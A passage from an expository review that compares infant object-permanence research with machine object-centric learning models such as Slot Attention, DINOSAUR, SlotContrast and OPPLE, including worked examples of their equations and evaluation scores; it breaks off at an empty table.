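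Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know the box is still there and that solid things do not pass through each other. In their view, young infants fail Piaget's test because they cannot yet combine two actions, removing the cloth and taking the toy. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the screen test and found the preference in four-and-a-half-month-olds and in the three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

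### The objection from familiarity

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that infants could produce this result without any idea of what is possible. Infants sometimes prefer a familiar event to a new one, particularly before they have finished taking it in. The full swing was the familiar motion, so infants who preferred the familiar would look longer at it, just as they would if it surprised them.

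The two accounts diverge if some infants habituate to a different event. Suppose that infants look for 20 seconds on average. On the surprise account, impossibility adds 5 seconds and possibility subtracts 5. On the familiarity account, a familiar screen motion adds 5 seconds and a new one subtracts 5, while a change in whether the box is present adds 3 and no change subtracts 3. These invented values give the following looking times:

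| Habituation event | Test event | Surprise | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swing, no box | Impossible | 25 | 28 |
| Full swing, no box | Possible | 15 | 18 |
| Swing that stops at the box | Impossible | 25 | 12 |
| Swing that stops at the box | Possible | 15 | 22 |

Both accounts predict that infants in the original design will look 10 seconds longer at the impossible event. Only the surprise account still predicts this if the infants are first habituated to the swing that stops at the box.

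Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events and tested each infant on four events. They concluded that looking depended on familiarity and novelty, not on whether an event was impossible. In a second experiment, 52 infants saw a screen motion on either three or seven trials before the test, and those with fewer trials were more likely to prefer the familiar motion.

Familiarity doesn't easily explain the results of the original control experiment. There, too, the full swing was familiar and the box was new, so infants should have preferred the full swing. Only those who saw the full swing first did, and only on the first pair of trials. Bogartz and colleagues did compare the two accounts directly, unlike the 1985 study, but they used a flat board instead of the solid box, which might have made it less obvious that the screen should stop. The screen test is therefore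 weak evidence on its own, and the case for early object permanence depends on similar results from other methods.

### Spelke's principles

Spelke (1990) proposed in *Principles of Object Perception* that infants use four principles to divide a scene into objects. The principles concern surface points, which are spots on the visible surfaces around the infant.

| Principle | What it states | An event that violates it |
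|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Two points belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them | A lifted object leaves its lower half on the table |
| Boundedness | Two points belong to different objects only if no such path links them, so objects cannot share a place | A screen swings through a solid box |
| Rigidity | If a motion can be seen as rigid, it is | An object changes shape while it is behind a screen |
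| No action at a distance | Separated objects move independently | A ball stops short of another, which starts to move |

The principles explain the results with the rod. Its two ends move together with no visible gap between them, and since separate objects should move independently, the ends must be connected. When the rod is still, none of the four principles determines whether its ends are connected. Spelke accepts that the principles leave some scenes unresolved. They do not separate a horse from its rider while the two move together, though they do rule out an object made up of the rider's head and a tree behind it.

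Spelke (1994), in *Initial knowledge*, reduced the list to three principles: cohesion, continuity and contact. Cohesion now includes boundedness, so an object violates it by merging with its neighbour as well as by falling apart. Continuity means that an object moves on a connected, unobstructed path. An object violates it by vanishing behind one screen and coming out from behind another without crossing the space between. Contact means that objects affect each other's motion if, and only if, they touch. A ball violates it by rolling into another without moving it or being deflected, or by moving another from a distance. Spelke dropped rigidity from the list, although Day and colleagues later built it into their network, OPPLE.

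Infants don't always treat an apparent violation of the principles as impossible. When four-month-olds saw something disappear behind one screen and something similar emerge from behind a second, with nothing crossing the gap between the screens, they seemed to infer that there were two objects. The principles can therefore help infants decide how many objects there are, as well as predict what an object will do.

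### Surfaces before objects

In her 1990 paper, Spelke also claims that the visual system works out how surfaces lie and move in three-dimensional space before it groups them into objects. The alternative is that it groups patches of the flat image on the retina that have similar colours or move together.

In 1987, Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke tested whether four-month-olds use an object's real motion or the motion of its image to perceive a partly hidden rod as complete. The infants sat in a chair that swung from side to side in front of the rod. In one condition the rod stood still, so its image moved across the infant's visual field. In the other the rod moved with the chair, so its image stayed almost in place. The infants perceived a complete rod only in the second condition, which suggests that they relied on the rod's motion through space rather than motion in the image.

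Experiments on touch support a similar conclusion. Infants held a ring in each hand under a cloth that hid the rings. If the rings could move only together, the infants later looked longer at a display of two separate rings, as though they had felt a single object. If the rings moved independently, they looked longer at connected rings. Spelke takes this as evidence that a single process finds objects by both sight and touch, but concedes that two separate processes might follow the same rules by coincidence.

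Spelke suggested that designers of machine vision could learn from this order, and some later models follow it. A network that receives only flat images has to recover depth and motion from them.

### Numbers, kinds and language

Infants can use their representations of objects for more than perceiving a scene. In *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage, raised a screen in front of it, and visibly added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, infants looked longer if only one doll was there. If they had instead seen a hand take away one of two dolls, they looked longer when two remained.

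Infants may do this without arithmetic, by keeping an object file, the temporary record described earlier, for each hidden doll. They could then notice a file without a doll or a doll without a file, and would not need a symbol for "two". Infants can track only a few objects at once, which supports this explanation because counting would not impose such a low limit. Feigenson and Carey, in *Tracking Individuals via Object-Files* (2003), hid objects in a box and measured how long infants of 12 to 14 months kept reaching for them. The infants kept track of one, two or three hidden objects but failed with four.

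Infants also seem to track objects before they sort them by kind. In *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996), Xu and Carey had a toy duck appear at one side of a screen and a toy truck at the other, never both at once. Twelve-month-olds expected two toys behind the screen, but ten-month-olds did so only if they had first seen both toys together. The younger infants could use position and movement to establish that there were two objects, but not the difference between a duck and a truck. In *Object individuation in infancy* (1998), Wilcox and Baillargeon found that even infants of nine and a half months could use an object's features in a different task, so the age at which infants can do this depends on the test.

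Spelke later proposed that language allows people to combine the separate core systems. In a study by Linda Hermer, described in the 1994 paper, an experimenter hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned the child around until the child was disoriented. Young children searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They used the shape of the room but did not combine it with the colour of the wall, although young children can use colour in other tasks. Adults use both, and a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" combines the two kinds of information.

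On this view, an infant who tracks a hidden doll represents an object but does not yet think symbolically. This appears to conflict with Fodor and Pylyshyn, who expected systematic thought even in animals without language. The two positions are compatible if thought can be systematic within one core system, for example about which object is in front of which, and people need language only to combine different systems.

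### Learned or innate?

Spelke gives two main reasons for thinking that infants do not learn the principles. The first is that infants' knowledge appears in a different order from the one that learning from experience would predict. Infants see objects fall and roll smoothly all around them, but every eye movement interrupts their view of an object, so experience should teach them gravity and inertia before continuity. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found the reverse. Infants of six and ten months inferred that a hidden object would follow a connected, unobstructed path, as four-month-olds had in earlier experiments, but infants of four and six months did not infer that it would move smoothly.

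Spelke points out that continuity, unlike smooth motion, holds without exception, and suggests that evolution might therefore have built it in. But a regularity without exceptions is also a good candidate for learning.

The other reason is that infants cannot learn how objects behave until they can pick them out, and they pick them out by these same principles. This argument applies less well to a learner that predicts images, like some of the networks described earlier, because it can learn from its prediction errors before it can pick out any objects.

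Newborns offer a more direct test. In *The Role of Three-dimensional Depth Cues in Infants' Perception*, Slater, Johnson, Spelke and colleagues (1994) showed a partly hidden moving rod to 16 babies about three days old. Afterwards, 14 of them looked longer at a complete rod than at a broken one, and the complete rod took up 70% of the looking time. Four-month-olds do the opposite, which suggests that newborns perceive only the visible pieces. In *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) made the task easier with a narrower block and a dotted background. Still, 13 of 16 newborns preferred the complete rod, although two-month-olds had succeeded with a narrow block.

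These results are evidence that infants lack the complete ability at birth, but not necessarily that they lack innate principles. Newborns may be unable to detect that the two ends move together, because the brain's motion detectors seem to develop in the second month. An innate principle could then have no effect until vision improved. Learning during the first two months would explain the change equally well.

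Experiments with chicks can distinguish between these possibilities because chicks walk soon after hatching and researchers can control everything they see. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers with video walls. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving object they meet and try to stay near it. For four days, eight chicks saw a single virtual object that was never hidden. When the object moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time near the screen hiding it during the first minute. Seven of the eight also succeeded when a screen covered the object and carried it to one side.

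Eight more chicks saw the object disappear behind screens thousands of times. For four of them, it always reappeared from behind the other screen, which would be impossible if it had moved along a continuous path. In the tests, these chicks still went to the screen where the object had vanished, as did the four raised with normal events. The groups were small, though Wood and colleagues collected many trials from each chick. A simple tendency to go where the object was last seen would also produce this behaviour, but that tendency would have to have persisted despite thousands of contrary examples.

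Experience still affects how chicks perceive objects. Earlier experiments had found that chicks raised with objects that jumped about in full view later did worse at finding hidden ones. Abilities present at hatching could also have been learned. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina as connected, moving patches, and Wood and colleagues suggest that these may train the brain to expect objects. It is uncertain how far the results apply to human babies, since newly hatched chicks apparently complete partly hidden shapes and human newborns do not.

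Researchers who think infants learn what they know about objects have proposed several ways this might happen. *How Infants Learn About the Visual World* (Johnson, 2010) describes infants learning by association, by actively putting together what they see, and by handling things while looking at them. *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) takes a more abstract approach, using a computer model that searches for short programs to explain its visual input.

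The model receives ten frames of a simple animation. A neural network converts each frame into a few maps, each marking where one kind of visual element appears. The model then tries programs built from basic operations, such as "move this map sideways by *n*" or "keep it constant", and favours those that are both simple and accurate. When a block passes behind a barrier, the program that moves it steadily gives the best prediction of its return, so the model continues to represent the block while it is hidden. Two blocks count as one object if they move together, because they then need only one program instead of two. The model can also learn about a block that melts, so it is not limited to rigid objects.

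Fränken and colleagues tested eight such miniature worlds and found that the search for programs usually needed no more than about 1,000 samples. They conclude that infants might infer the properties of objects very early by a general learning process. But the model's programmers gave it a basic operation that shifts a whole shape without changing it, which makes rigid motion one of the simplest things the model can express. The model still had to learn which shapes persist and how they move.

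## Slot Attention: objects found by competition for pixels

Slot Attention starts with less built-in knowledge than the program-search model of infants. Locatello and colleagues introduced it in 2020, training it on still images and giving it no operation for moving a shape. They did build in a set of slots and a rule that divides each image patch among them. Newer systems outperform the original network, but many models of objects in photographs and video still use its central step.

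### One round, step by step

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, first turns each patch of the image into a feature vector and adds a code for the patch's position. The algorithm then draws the starting slots at random from a single bell-shaped distribution with a learned mean and spread. The slots have to start out different because they share all their weights, so two identical slots would receive identical updates and stay identical. Because the slots come from the same distribution, any slot can come to represent any object, and a user can add more slots after training.

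Next, the network scores every patch against every slot. For patch *x*ᵢ and slot *s*ⱼ the score is

*M*ᵢⱼ = *k*(*x*ᵢ) · *q*(*s*ⱼ) / √*D*

Here *k* and *q* are learned linear maps that turn both vectors into lists of *D* numbers. The dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, so a patch scores high with a slot that resembles it. A function called the softmax then turns each patch's scores into shares:

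*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of one patch always add up to 1. Suppose a patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, slot A gets 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 of the patch and slot B gets 0.12. With two more patches, the shares might be:

| Patch | Score with A | Score with B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
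| Red cube, left side | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Red cube, right side | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the patches:

*u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*(*x*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ / Σₗ *a*ₗⱼ

The map *v* is also learned. This time the sum in the denominator runs over the patches. Slot A's shares add up to 1.88, and dividing them by that sum gives weights of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14. If *v* measured only redness, with 1 for the cube and 0 for the ball, slot A would receive 0.86 and slot B 0.35.

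A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends an old state with new input, uses this mean to update the slot. Slot A now tends to be redder than slot B, so the cube's patches are likely to score even higher with A in the next round. Locatello and colleagues trained the network with three rounds. After the first round, a slot could still hold parts of several objects, but by the second most slots had specialised.

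The slots compete because the softmax runs over the slots, separately for each patch. If slot A's score for the first patch rose from 2 to 3, slot B's share of that patch would fall from 0.12 to 0.05. In the usual form of attention, the softmax runs over the patches, separately for each slot. Slot A's weights would then be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 whatever slot B's scores were, so both slots could attend to the cube and neither to the ball. When Locatello and colleagues ran the softmax over the patches instead, performance fell sharply.

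The network learns by reconstructing the picture from the slots. A decoder copies each slot to every position of a grid and computes a colour *c*ₖ and a mask value for each pixel. A second softmax over the slots turns the mask values into shares *m*ₖ, and the final colour of the pixel is Σₖ *m*ₖ*c*ₖ.

### What the scores measure

Researchers usually judge these networks by comparing their masks with the objects' true outlines. The grids below show a cube (C) and a ball (B) on an empty background, followed by two attempts to divide the scene among numbered slots.

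| True objects | Loose masks | Tight masks |
|---|---|---|
| C C · · | 1 1 1 2 | 1 1 3 3 |
| C C · · | 1 1 1 2 | 1 1 3 3 |
| · · B B | 1 1 2 2 | 3 3 1 2 |
| · · B B | 1 1 2 2 | 3 3 2 2 |

The loose masks separate the cube from the ball perfectly but also cover the background. The tight masks leave the background to a third slot but assign one pixel of the ball to the cube's slot.

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, ignores the background and looks at pairs of object pixels. It counts the pairs that belong together in both the true scene and the prediction (*a*), and corrects for the number expected by chance (*e*):

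FG-ARI = (*a* − *e*) / (*m* − *e*)

The eight object pixels form 28 pairs. In the true scene, 12 pairs have both pixels in the same object. The tight masks put both pixels in the same slot for 13 pairs, and 9 pairs meet both conditions, so *a* = 9. The number expected by chance is *e* = 12 × 13 / 28 = 5.57. The reference value *m* is the average of 12 and 13, or 12.5. The tight masks therefore score 0.49, while the loose masks score a perfect 1 and random grouping scores about 0.

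Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels a mask and an object share by the number covered by at least one of them. Mean best overlap (mBO) finds the mask with the highest IoU for each true object and averages those IoUs across the objects.

| Score | Loose masks | Tight masks |
|---|---|---|
| FG-ARI | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| IoU for the cube | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| IoU for the ball | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
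| mBO | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The two scores rank the attempts in opposite orders. FG-ARI doesn't penalise a mask for spilling into the background. IoU is 0 for any mask that misses the object, no matter how narrowly. mBO doesn't penalise extra masks in the background, and it can match the same mask to two objects. All three depend on what the annotators chose to outline, and none measures whether a slot encodes its object's colour or distance.

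Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, add that scoring masks and answers separately can hide a mismatch between them. A system may answer a question about the cube correctly using a slot whose mask lies elsewhere. Their combined score credits a correct answer only to the extent that the slots that most influenced it cover the relevant objects.

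### Success on simple scenes

Slot Attention reached an FG-ARI (multiplied by 100) of 98.8 on computer-generated scenes with up to six solid objects. A network that mapped the image features directly to an ordered list of slots reached 60.4. On scenes of three simple block shapes, Slot Attention averaged 99.5, but this average excludes one of the five training runs, in which the network cut the images into stripes.

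Slot Attention is closely related to k-means, a standard method that sorts points into clusters around moving centres. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned parts of the update, leaving a version of k-means, the FG-ARI on the six-object scenes was still 75.5. Much of the grouping therefore comes from clustering similar features.

This suggests that the network may be grouping colours instead of objects. Locatello and colleagues accept that the algorithm doesn't distinguish objects from colours or regions, and say that the training task has to make it pick out objects. A network trained on grey versions of the simple scenes scored 98.5, so colour was not essential there. But the score was 69.4 with flat white shapes on black, where only the outlines could help.

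They also expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, which Day and colleagues later examined in textured 3D rooms. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger version of Slot Attention on scans of real objects in front of detailed backgrounds, and it did about as well as cutting every image into the same rectangular blocks.

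### From pixels to pretrained features

Seitzer and colleagues blamed the training target. A network can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, which requires no information about objects. Their model, DINOSAUR, keeps the slots but reconstructs the output of DINO, a vision network that others had trained on a large image collection without using labels. DINO gives similar vectors to patches of the same object even when their colours differ. If *h* is the set of DINO vectors for an image and *y* is the decoder's attempt to reproduce them from the slots, the error is

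*L* = ‖*y* − *h*‖²

DINOSAUR can also use DINO to encode the image, but the important change was the new target, not the better input. Seitzer and colleagues found that slots still produced stripes when they received DINO features but had to reconstruct pixels, while an encoder trained from scratch to reproduce DINO features did about as well as the DINO encoder.

With a simple decoder and an encoder trained from scratch, DINOSAUR scored 40.9 for FG-ARI and 27.9 for mBO on COCO, a set of everyday photographs that often contain dozens of objects. Earlier slot models had failed on such images. The change also introduced a new kind of error, in which DINOSAUR sometimes puts several objects of the same kind into one slot because DINO's vectors reflect what a thing is. This happened more often with a powerful transformer decoder than with the simple one, which decoded each slot separately.

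### Keeping the same slot through a video

A network that divides each frame well may still put a dog in slot 2 at one moment and in slot 5 at the next. Earlier video models reduced this problem by starting each frame from the slots of the previous one, but they often switched slots when objects hid each other. SlotContrast, which Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, adds a penalty for such switches to DINOSAUR's feature error. For slot *i* at time *t* the penalty is

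ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁, *s*ᵢ,ₜ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁, *s*′)/τ) ]

The function sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty responds to similarity. The sum runs over the other slots *s*′. With only one other slot and τ = 1, if a slot has a similarity of 0.9 to its own successor and 0.1 to the other slot, the penalty is −0.8. If the two slots swap objects, the penalty rises to +0.8.

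The network could meet the training objective by learning starting slots that differ greatly and barely changing them, whatever the video contains. Manasyan and colleagues therefore include slots from other videos in the sum. The starting slots are the same for every video, so slot 1 can differ between videos only if it encodes something about their contents.

On artificial videos of everyday objects, the penalty raised FG-ARI from 49.7 to 69.3. When the penalty compared slots only within the same video, FG-ARI was 54.8. The gain was much smaller on the real videos of YouTube-VIS, where FG-ARI rose from 35.3 to 38.0 and mBO from 31.4 to 33.7. Manasyan and colleagues computed these scores over whole videos, so the scores fall when an object switches slots.

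They also tested objects that disappeared completely behind others, as the doll does behind the screen in the infant experiments. The mBO for these objects was 21 with the penalty and 16 without it. SlotContrast can sometimes recover an object after it has been hidden, but these scores are too low to show reliable object permanence. Even so, researchers already use its slots as input for planning, for example in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026).

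### How many slots, and which objects?

Progress on photographs since DINOSAUR has been slow by these measures. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) retrained DINOSAUR on COCO with features from DINOv2, the successor to DINO. They also tested a two-level model that first finds parts and then groups them into objects.

| Model | Slots | FG-ARI | mBO |
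|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 7 | 39.9 | 28.0 |
| DINOSAUR | 35 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| Parts first, then objects | 7 for objects | 41.3 | 27.9 |

The first two rows show how much the results depend on the number of slots, which the designer chooses. With too few slots, several objects have to share one, and with too many, the network tends to split objects. Extra slots did little harm in the simple scenes of 2020, but in photographs, going from 7 to 35 slots halved the FG-ARI. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) sets the number of slots to the largest number of objects that could appear, which is possible only when the designer knows the environment.

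One remedy is to let some slots go unused. On artificial videos, the number of slots SlotContrast used roughly followed the number of objects, apart from two or three slots for the background. SlotContrast learns a specific starting vector for each slot, which improved its scores but fixes the maximum number of slots in advance.

A better way to choose the number of slots would still not settle what counts as an object. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues give the example of a chair, which could be treated as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. Reconstruction doesn't favour any of these divisions, since all of them can reproduce the image.

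They tested whether two levels of slots would solve the problem, using photographs in which annotators had outlined both objects and their parts. A part counted as found if a mask overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. The parts-first model found 1.7% of the parts, and a model that first found objects and then divided them found 2.2%. The models nearly always matched a part to its object correctly when they found both, but they found both for fewer than 1% of the parts. Evidently, having two levels of slots is not enough to make one level correspond to parts such as wheels and the other to objects such as cars.

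Defenders of slots can reply that the question has no single answer, because a mechanic needs the wheel and a pedestrian needs the car. Locatello and colleagues rely on the task to determine the grouping, and the network they trained to list objects supports this. It received no outlines, but its attention still divided the scene into objects with an FG-ARI of 78.0. However, the labels specified what counted as an object, so this reply is less helpful for a learner without labels.

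Infants seem to use movement to solve part of the problem, as they did with the rod behind the block. Still images don't show a wheel moving with its car, so a network trained on them can use only appearance. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that still images alone probably contain too little information to determine which parts make up a whole.

### Has segmentation made slots unnecessary?

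*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that other methods have largely achieved the original goal of slots. General-purpose segmentation networks can now outline almost anything in a picture, including kinds of objects absent from their training data. A second network can then encode each cut-out separately, which gives one code per object without a fixed number of slots.

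They compared two such networks, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), with an improved version of DINOSAUR on artificial scenes of 11 to 23 objects:

| Method | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Improved DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether isolating objects helps a classifier that relies too much on backgrounds, for instance by associating water birds with water. They cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and passed it to CLIP. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, accuracy for the hardest group of pictures rose from 83.6% to 92.1% with DINOSAUR's masks and to 96.0% with HQES's.

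These gains are an upper limit, because the method used the correct answer to choose which cut-out to classify. When it had to choose without the answer, the HQES result fell to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, another test, it scored 88.6%, worse than the 91.9% CLIP scored on the uncut pictures. Good outlines are therefore not enough even to name one thing in a photograph, because the method must also select the relevant object, which Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge remains a major problem.

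Slots also seem to lose information that their masks could provide. Dey and colleagues took the masks from the improved DINOSAUR and averaged the DINOv2 features inside each one. A probe identified the object's category from these averages 61.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% from the slots. With DINOSAUR's original training method and DINOv2 features, the two results were almost identical, at 62.8%, so using slots doesn't necessarily cause this loss.

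The main reply to Rubinstein and colleagues is that HQES and SAM were trained with labels. HQES learned from about 151,000 images with outlined objects, and SAM from 11 million images with masks. Their success helps an engineer who needs objects, but it doesn't show how a learner could discover objects without being given outlines. Singh and colleagues compare only unsupervised methods because learning without labels was the original aim. They do agree with Rubinstein and colleagues that mask scores are a poor guide to whether a representation is useful.

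Another reply is that outlining the objects in one picture doesn't locate them in depth or follow them over time. Segmentation networks are improving at these tasks too, and SAM 2 follows objects through video, though it also learned from labelled data.

Rubinstein and colleagues question whether learning has to be strictly unsupervised, and suggest that engineers should use all available data. For models of human development, they say the training signals should be only those a child could receive. Infants don't receive object outlines, but they see things move and have information about depth, and several slot models have already used both.

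## OPPLE: objects learned by predicting the next view of a 3D room

OPPLE (Object Perception by Predictive LEarning), a network developed by Day and colleagues, also uses movement and depth. It receives no measurements of how far away things are or how they move, so it has to estimate both to predict what a moving observer will see next. Day and colleagues suggest that the brain may also divide scenes into objects to predict what it will see.

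### What the network receives

During training OPPLE receives:

- three successive images of the same room
- the distance and angle by which the observer moved and turned between them
- the camera's optical parameters, which relate each pixel to a direction in space
- fixed equations for how the points on a rigid object move and how the observer's own movement changes the view

It also assumes that objects keep the same speed over the three images and that the background stands still. It gets no outlines, depths or object positions. After training, it can analyse a single image.

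Day and colleagues made the training images with Unity, a game engine. Each of the 90,000 scenes was a square room in which three objects of random shape, size and texture moved and turned at constant speeds. The camera took small random steps to imitate an exploring infant. Both the objects and the walls had complex patterns, so colour alone did not reliably show where an object ended. Removing sequences with collisions left 275,000 sets of three images.

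### Depth and objects from one image

OPPLE has three networks that learn together. The first estimates the distance from the camera to every pixel. It is a U-Net, a common design that shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then expands it back to full size, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail.

The second network finds the objects. Like the first, it begins by summarising the image. A recurrent network, which produces its outputs one after another, then turns the summary into one vector per object, up to three. Each vector is a slot, but unlike in Slot Attention, some of its numbers have a fixed meaning. Three give the object's position in the room, and others give the direction it faces.

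The network turns each object's code into a map of scores over the image. A softmax then divides each pixel among the objects, as in Slot Attention, except that here the background also gets a share.

### Matching objects between images

To estimate an object's velocity, OPPLE needs its position in two images. The recurrent network might list the cube first in one image and second in the next, so OPPLE can't simply compare the first slot with the first slot. Instead, ten numbers in each slot serve as an identity code. The more similar the identity codes of object *k* in the second image and object *l* in the first, the higher their matching score *r*ₖₗ. The scores for each object add up to 1, and the estimated velocity is a weighted average:

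*v*ₖ = Σₗ *r*ₖₗ (*x*ₖ − *x*ₗ)

Here *x*ₖ is the object's current position and *x*ₗ is the earlier position of a candidate, corrected for the observer's movement. Suppose an object is now 0.2 units to the right of where the cube was and 2.0 units to the right of where the ball was. If it is the cube, its true velocity is 0.2. With matching scores of 0.9 for the cube and 0.1 for the ball, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.38, almost twice the true value. Poor matching therefore makes the prediction worse, so training the network to reduce prediction error encourages it to learn distinct identity codes.

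### Why prediction teaches segmentation

OPPLE predicts most of the third image by warping the second, which means moving each pixel to where it should appear next. It first uses the estimated depth to place the pixel at a point *m* in the room. The point's new position relative to the camera is

*m*′ = *C* [*R*(*m* − *x*) + *x* + *v* − *u*]

where *x* is the centre of the object, *v* is its velocity and *u* is the velocity of the camera. *R* turns the point around the object's centre, and *C* corrects for the turning of the camera. The camera parameters then convert *m*′ back into a position in the image.

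As an example, take a point at (0.5, 0, 4), meaning 0.5 units to the right of the camera, at the same height and 4 units away. It lies on an object that moves 0.2 to the right while the camera moves 0.5 forward, and neither one turns. The images are 128 pixels wide and the camera has a 90-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of 64 pixels. The point's horizontal position in the image, measured from the centre, is 64 times its distance to the right divided by its distance from the camera, so it starts at 64 × 0.5 / 4 = 8.0 pixels. Its predicted position in the next image depends on what the network has assigned it to:

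| Assigned to | New position relative to camera | Pixels right of centre |
|---|---|---|
| Moving object | (0.7, 0, 3.5) | 12.8 |
| Static background | (0.5, 0, 3.5) | 9.1 |

The first prediction is correct. The second puts the point's colour 3.7 pixels too far to the left, so the predicted image doesn't match the real one, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. The correction can be gradual because the assignment is fractional. If the object has a 60% share of the pixel, 60% of the colour moves to 12.8 and 40% to 9.1, and increasing the object's share improves the prediction. On a plain surface, the misplaced colour would look much like its neighbours and cause little error. Complex textures should therefore make this kind of learning easier, even though they make grouping by colour harder.

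One shift is not enough to identify an object. A static point only 1.33 units away would also move from 8.0 to 12.8 pixels, so the network could remove the error by misjudging the distance. But that wrong distance would give a wrong prediction when the camera moves differently. If the camera stood still, for example, a static point would stay at 8.0, while the point on the moving object would shift to 11.2. Only correct depths and correct assignments together predict the images well across many camera movements, so it makes sense to learn them together.

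When two points land on the same pixel, OPPLE gives more weight to the nearer one, since near objects hide far ones.

### Areas that come into view

Warping can't predict a piece of wall that was hidden behind an object in the second image. Day and colleagues added the third network, the imagination network, for such areas. For each object and the background, it receives the matching part of the image and depth map and the estimated movements, then draws the next view directly. It has no equations for geometry and relies on what rooms usually look like.

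The final prediction combines the two images pixel by pixel:

*I* = *W* · *I*(warped) + (1 − *W*) · *I*(imagined)

The weight *W* is 1 where enough pixels from the second image land and falls toward 0 where none do. The imagined image is blurrier, but it usually fills only small gaps.

### The training error

The total error has five terms:

*L* = *L*(image) + *λ* [*L*(location) + *L*(pose) + *L*(centre) + *L*(collapse)]

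The constant *λ*, which Day and colleagues set to 1, controls the weight of the last four.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Image | Squared difference between the predicted and actual third image |
| Location | Difference between an object's predicted position and the position OPPLE estimates from the third image |
| Pose | The same kind of difference for the direction an object faces |
| Centre | Distance between an object's estimated position and the average position of its pixels |
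| Collapse | Estimated positions that are too similar in unrelated scenes |

Only the image term compares a prediction with data from outside the network. The location and pose terms measure how well OPPLE's own estimates agree. The network could make its position estimates agree by giving every object in every scene the same position, which the collapse term discourages.

### Results in textured rooms

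Day and colleagues tested the networks on 4,000 new images. One of the models compared with OPPLE was O3V, from Henderson and Lampert's (2020) *Unsupervised object-centric video generation and decomposition in 3D*. Another, AMD, also learns from movement but gives each mask a single shift across the flat image. In the table, IoU is the average overlap with the true objects and background.

| Network | FG-ARI | IoU |
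|---|---|---|
| OPPLE | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| OPPLE with only the image term | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| OPPLE without warping | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| O3V | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Slot Attention, larger version | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Slot Attention | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| AMD | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Slot Attention, which reached 0.99 on simpler computer-generated scenes, often grouped scattered background patches with similar colours or patterns. AMD's failure suggests that movement alone isn't enough to find objects. When the camera moves forward, near points shift further than distant ones, so a single shift can't describe a whole wall or a large object. OPPLE's low score without warping is the best evidence that it learned to find objects by predicting movement in 3D, and not just by using slots.

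The comparison favours OPPLE in some respects. OPPLE assumes rigid objects, constant speeds and a static background, and the test rooms met all three assumptions. Slot Attention learned from still images, without information about movement. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over four training runs.

OPPLE's depth estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the true depths. For object positions, the correlation was 0.86 for viewing angle but only 0.51 for distance. OPPLE tended to underestimate the distance of far objects and to place an object's pixels too close to the wall behind it. It could not learn the height of an object's centre, because the objects never moved up or down. Large and near objects were easier to segment, probably because they shift more in the image.

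Day and colleagues also tested OPPLE on two other sets of scenes. In simpler rooms where the camera circled the centre, the depth correlation rose to 0.99 but FG-ARI was only 0.37. On MOVi-E, a set of realistic scenes with falling and colliding objects, FG-ARI was 0.38. OPPLE often put several of these objects into one mask, and Day and colleagues suspect this was because objects that fell at the same time had similar speeds.

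### Learning the rules of motion

A newborn is unlikely to have matrix equations for rigid motion built into its brain, so Day and colleagues trained another version of OPPLE in which small neural networks learned how points move with an object and how self-motion changes the view. These networks learned from the same error as the rest of OPPLE.

| Measure | Equations provided | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
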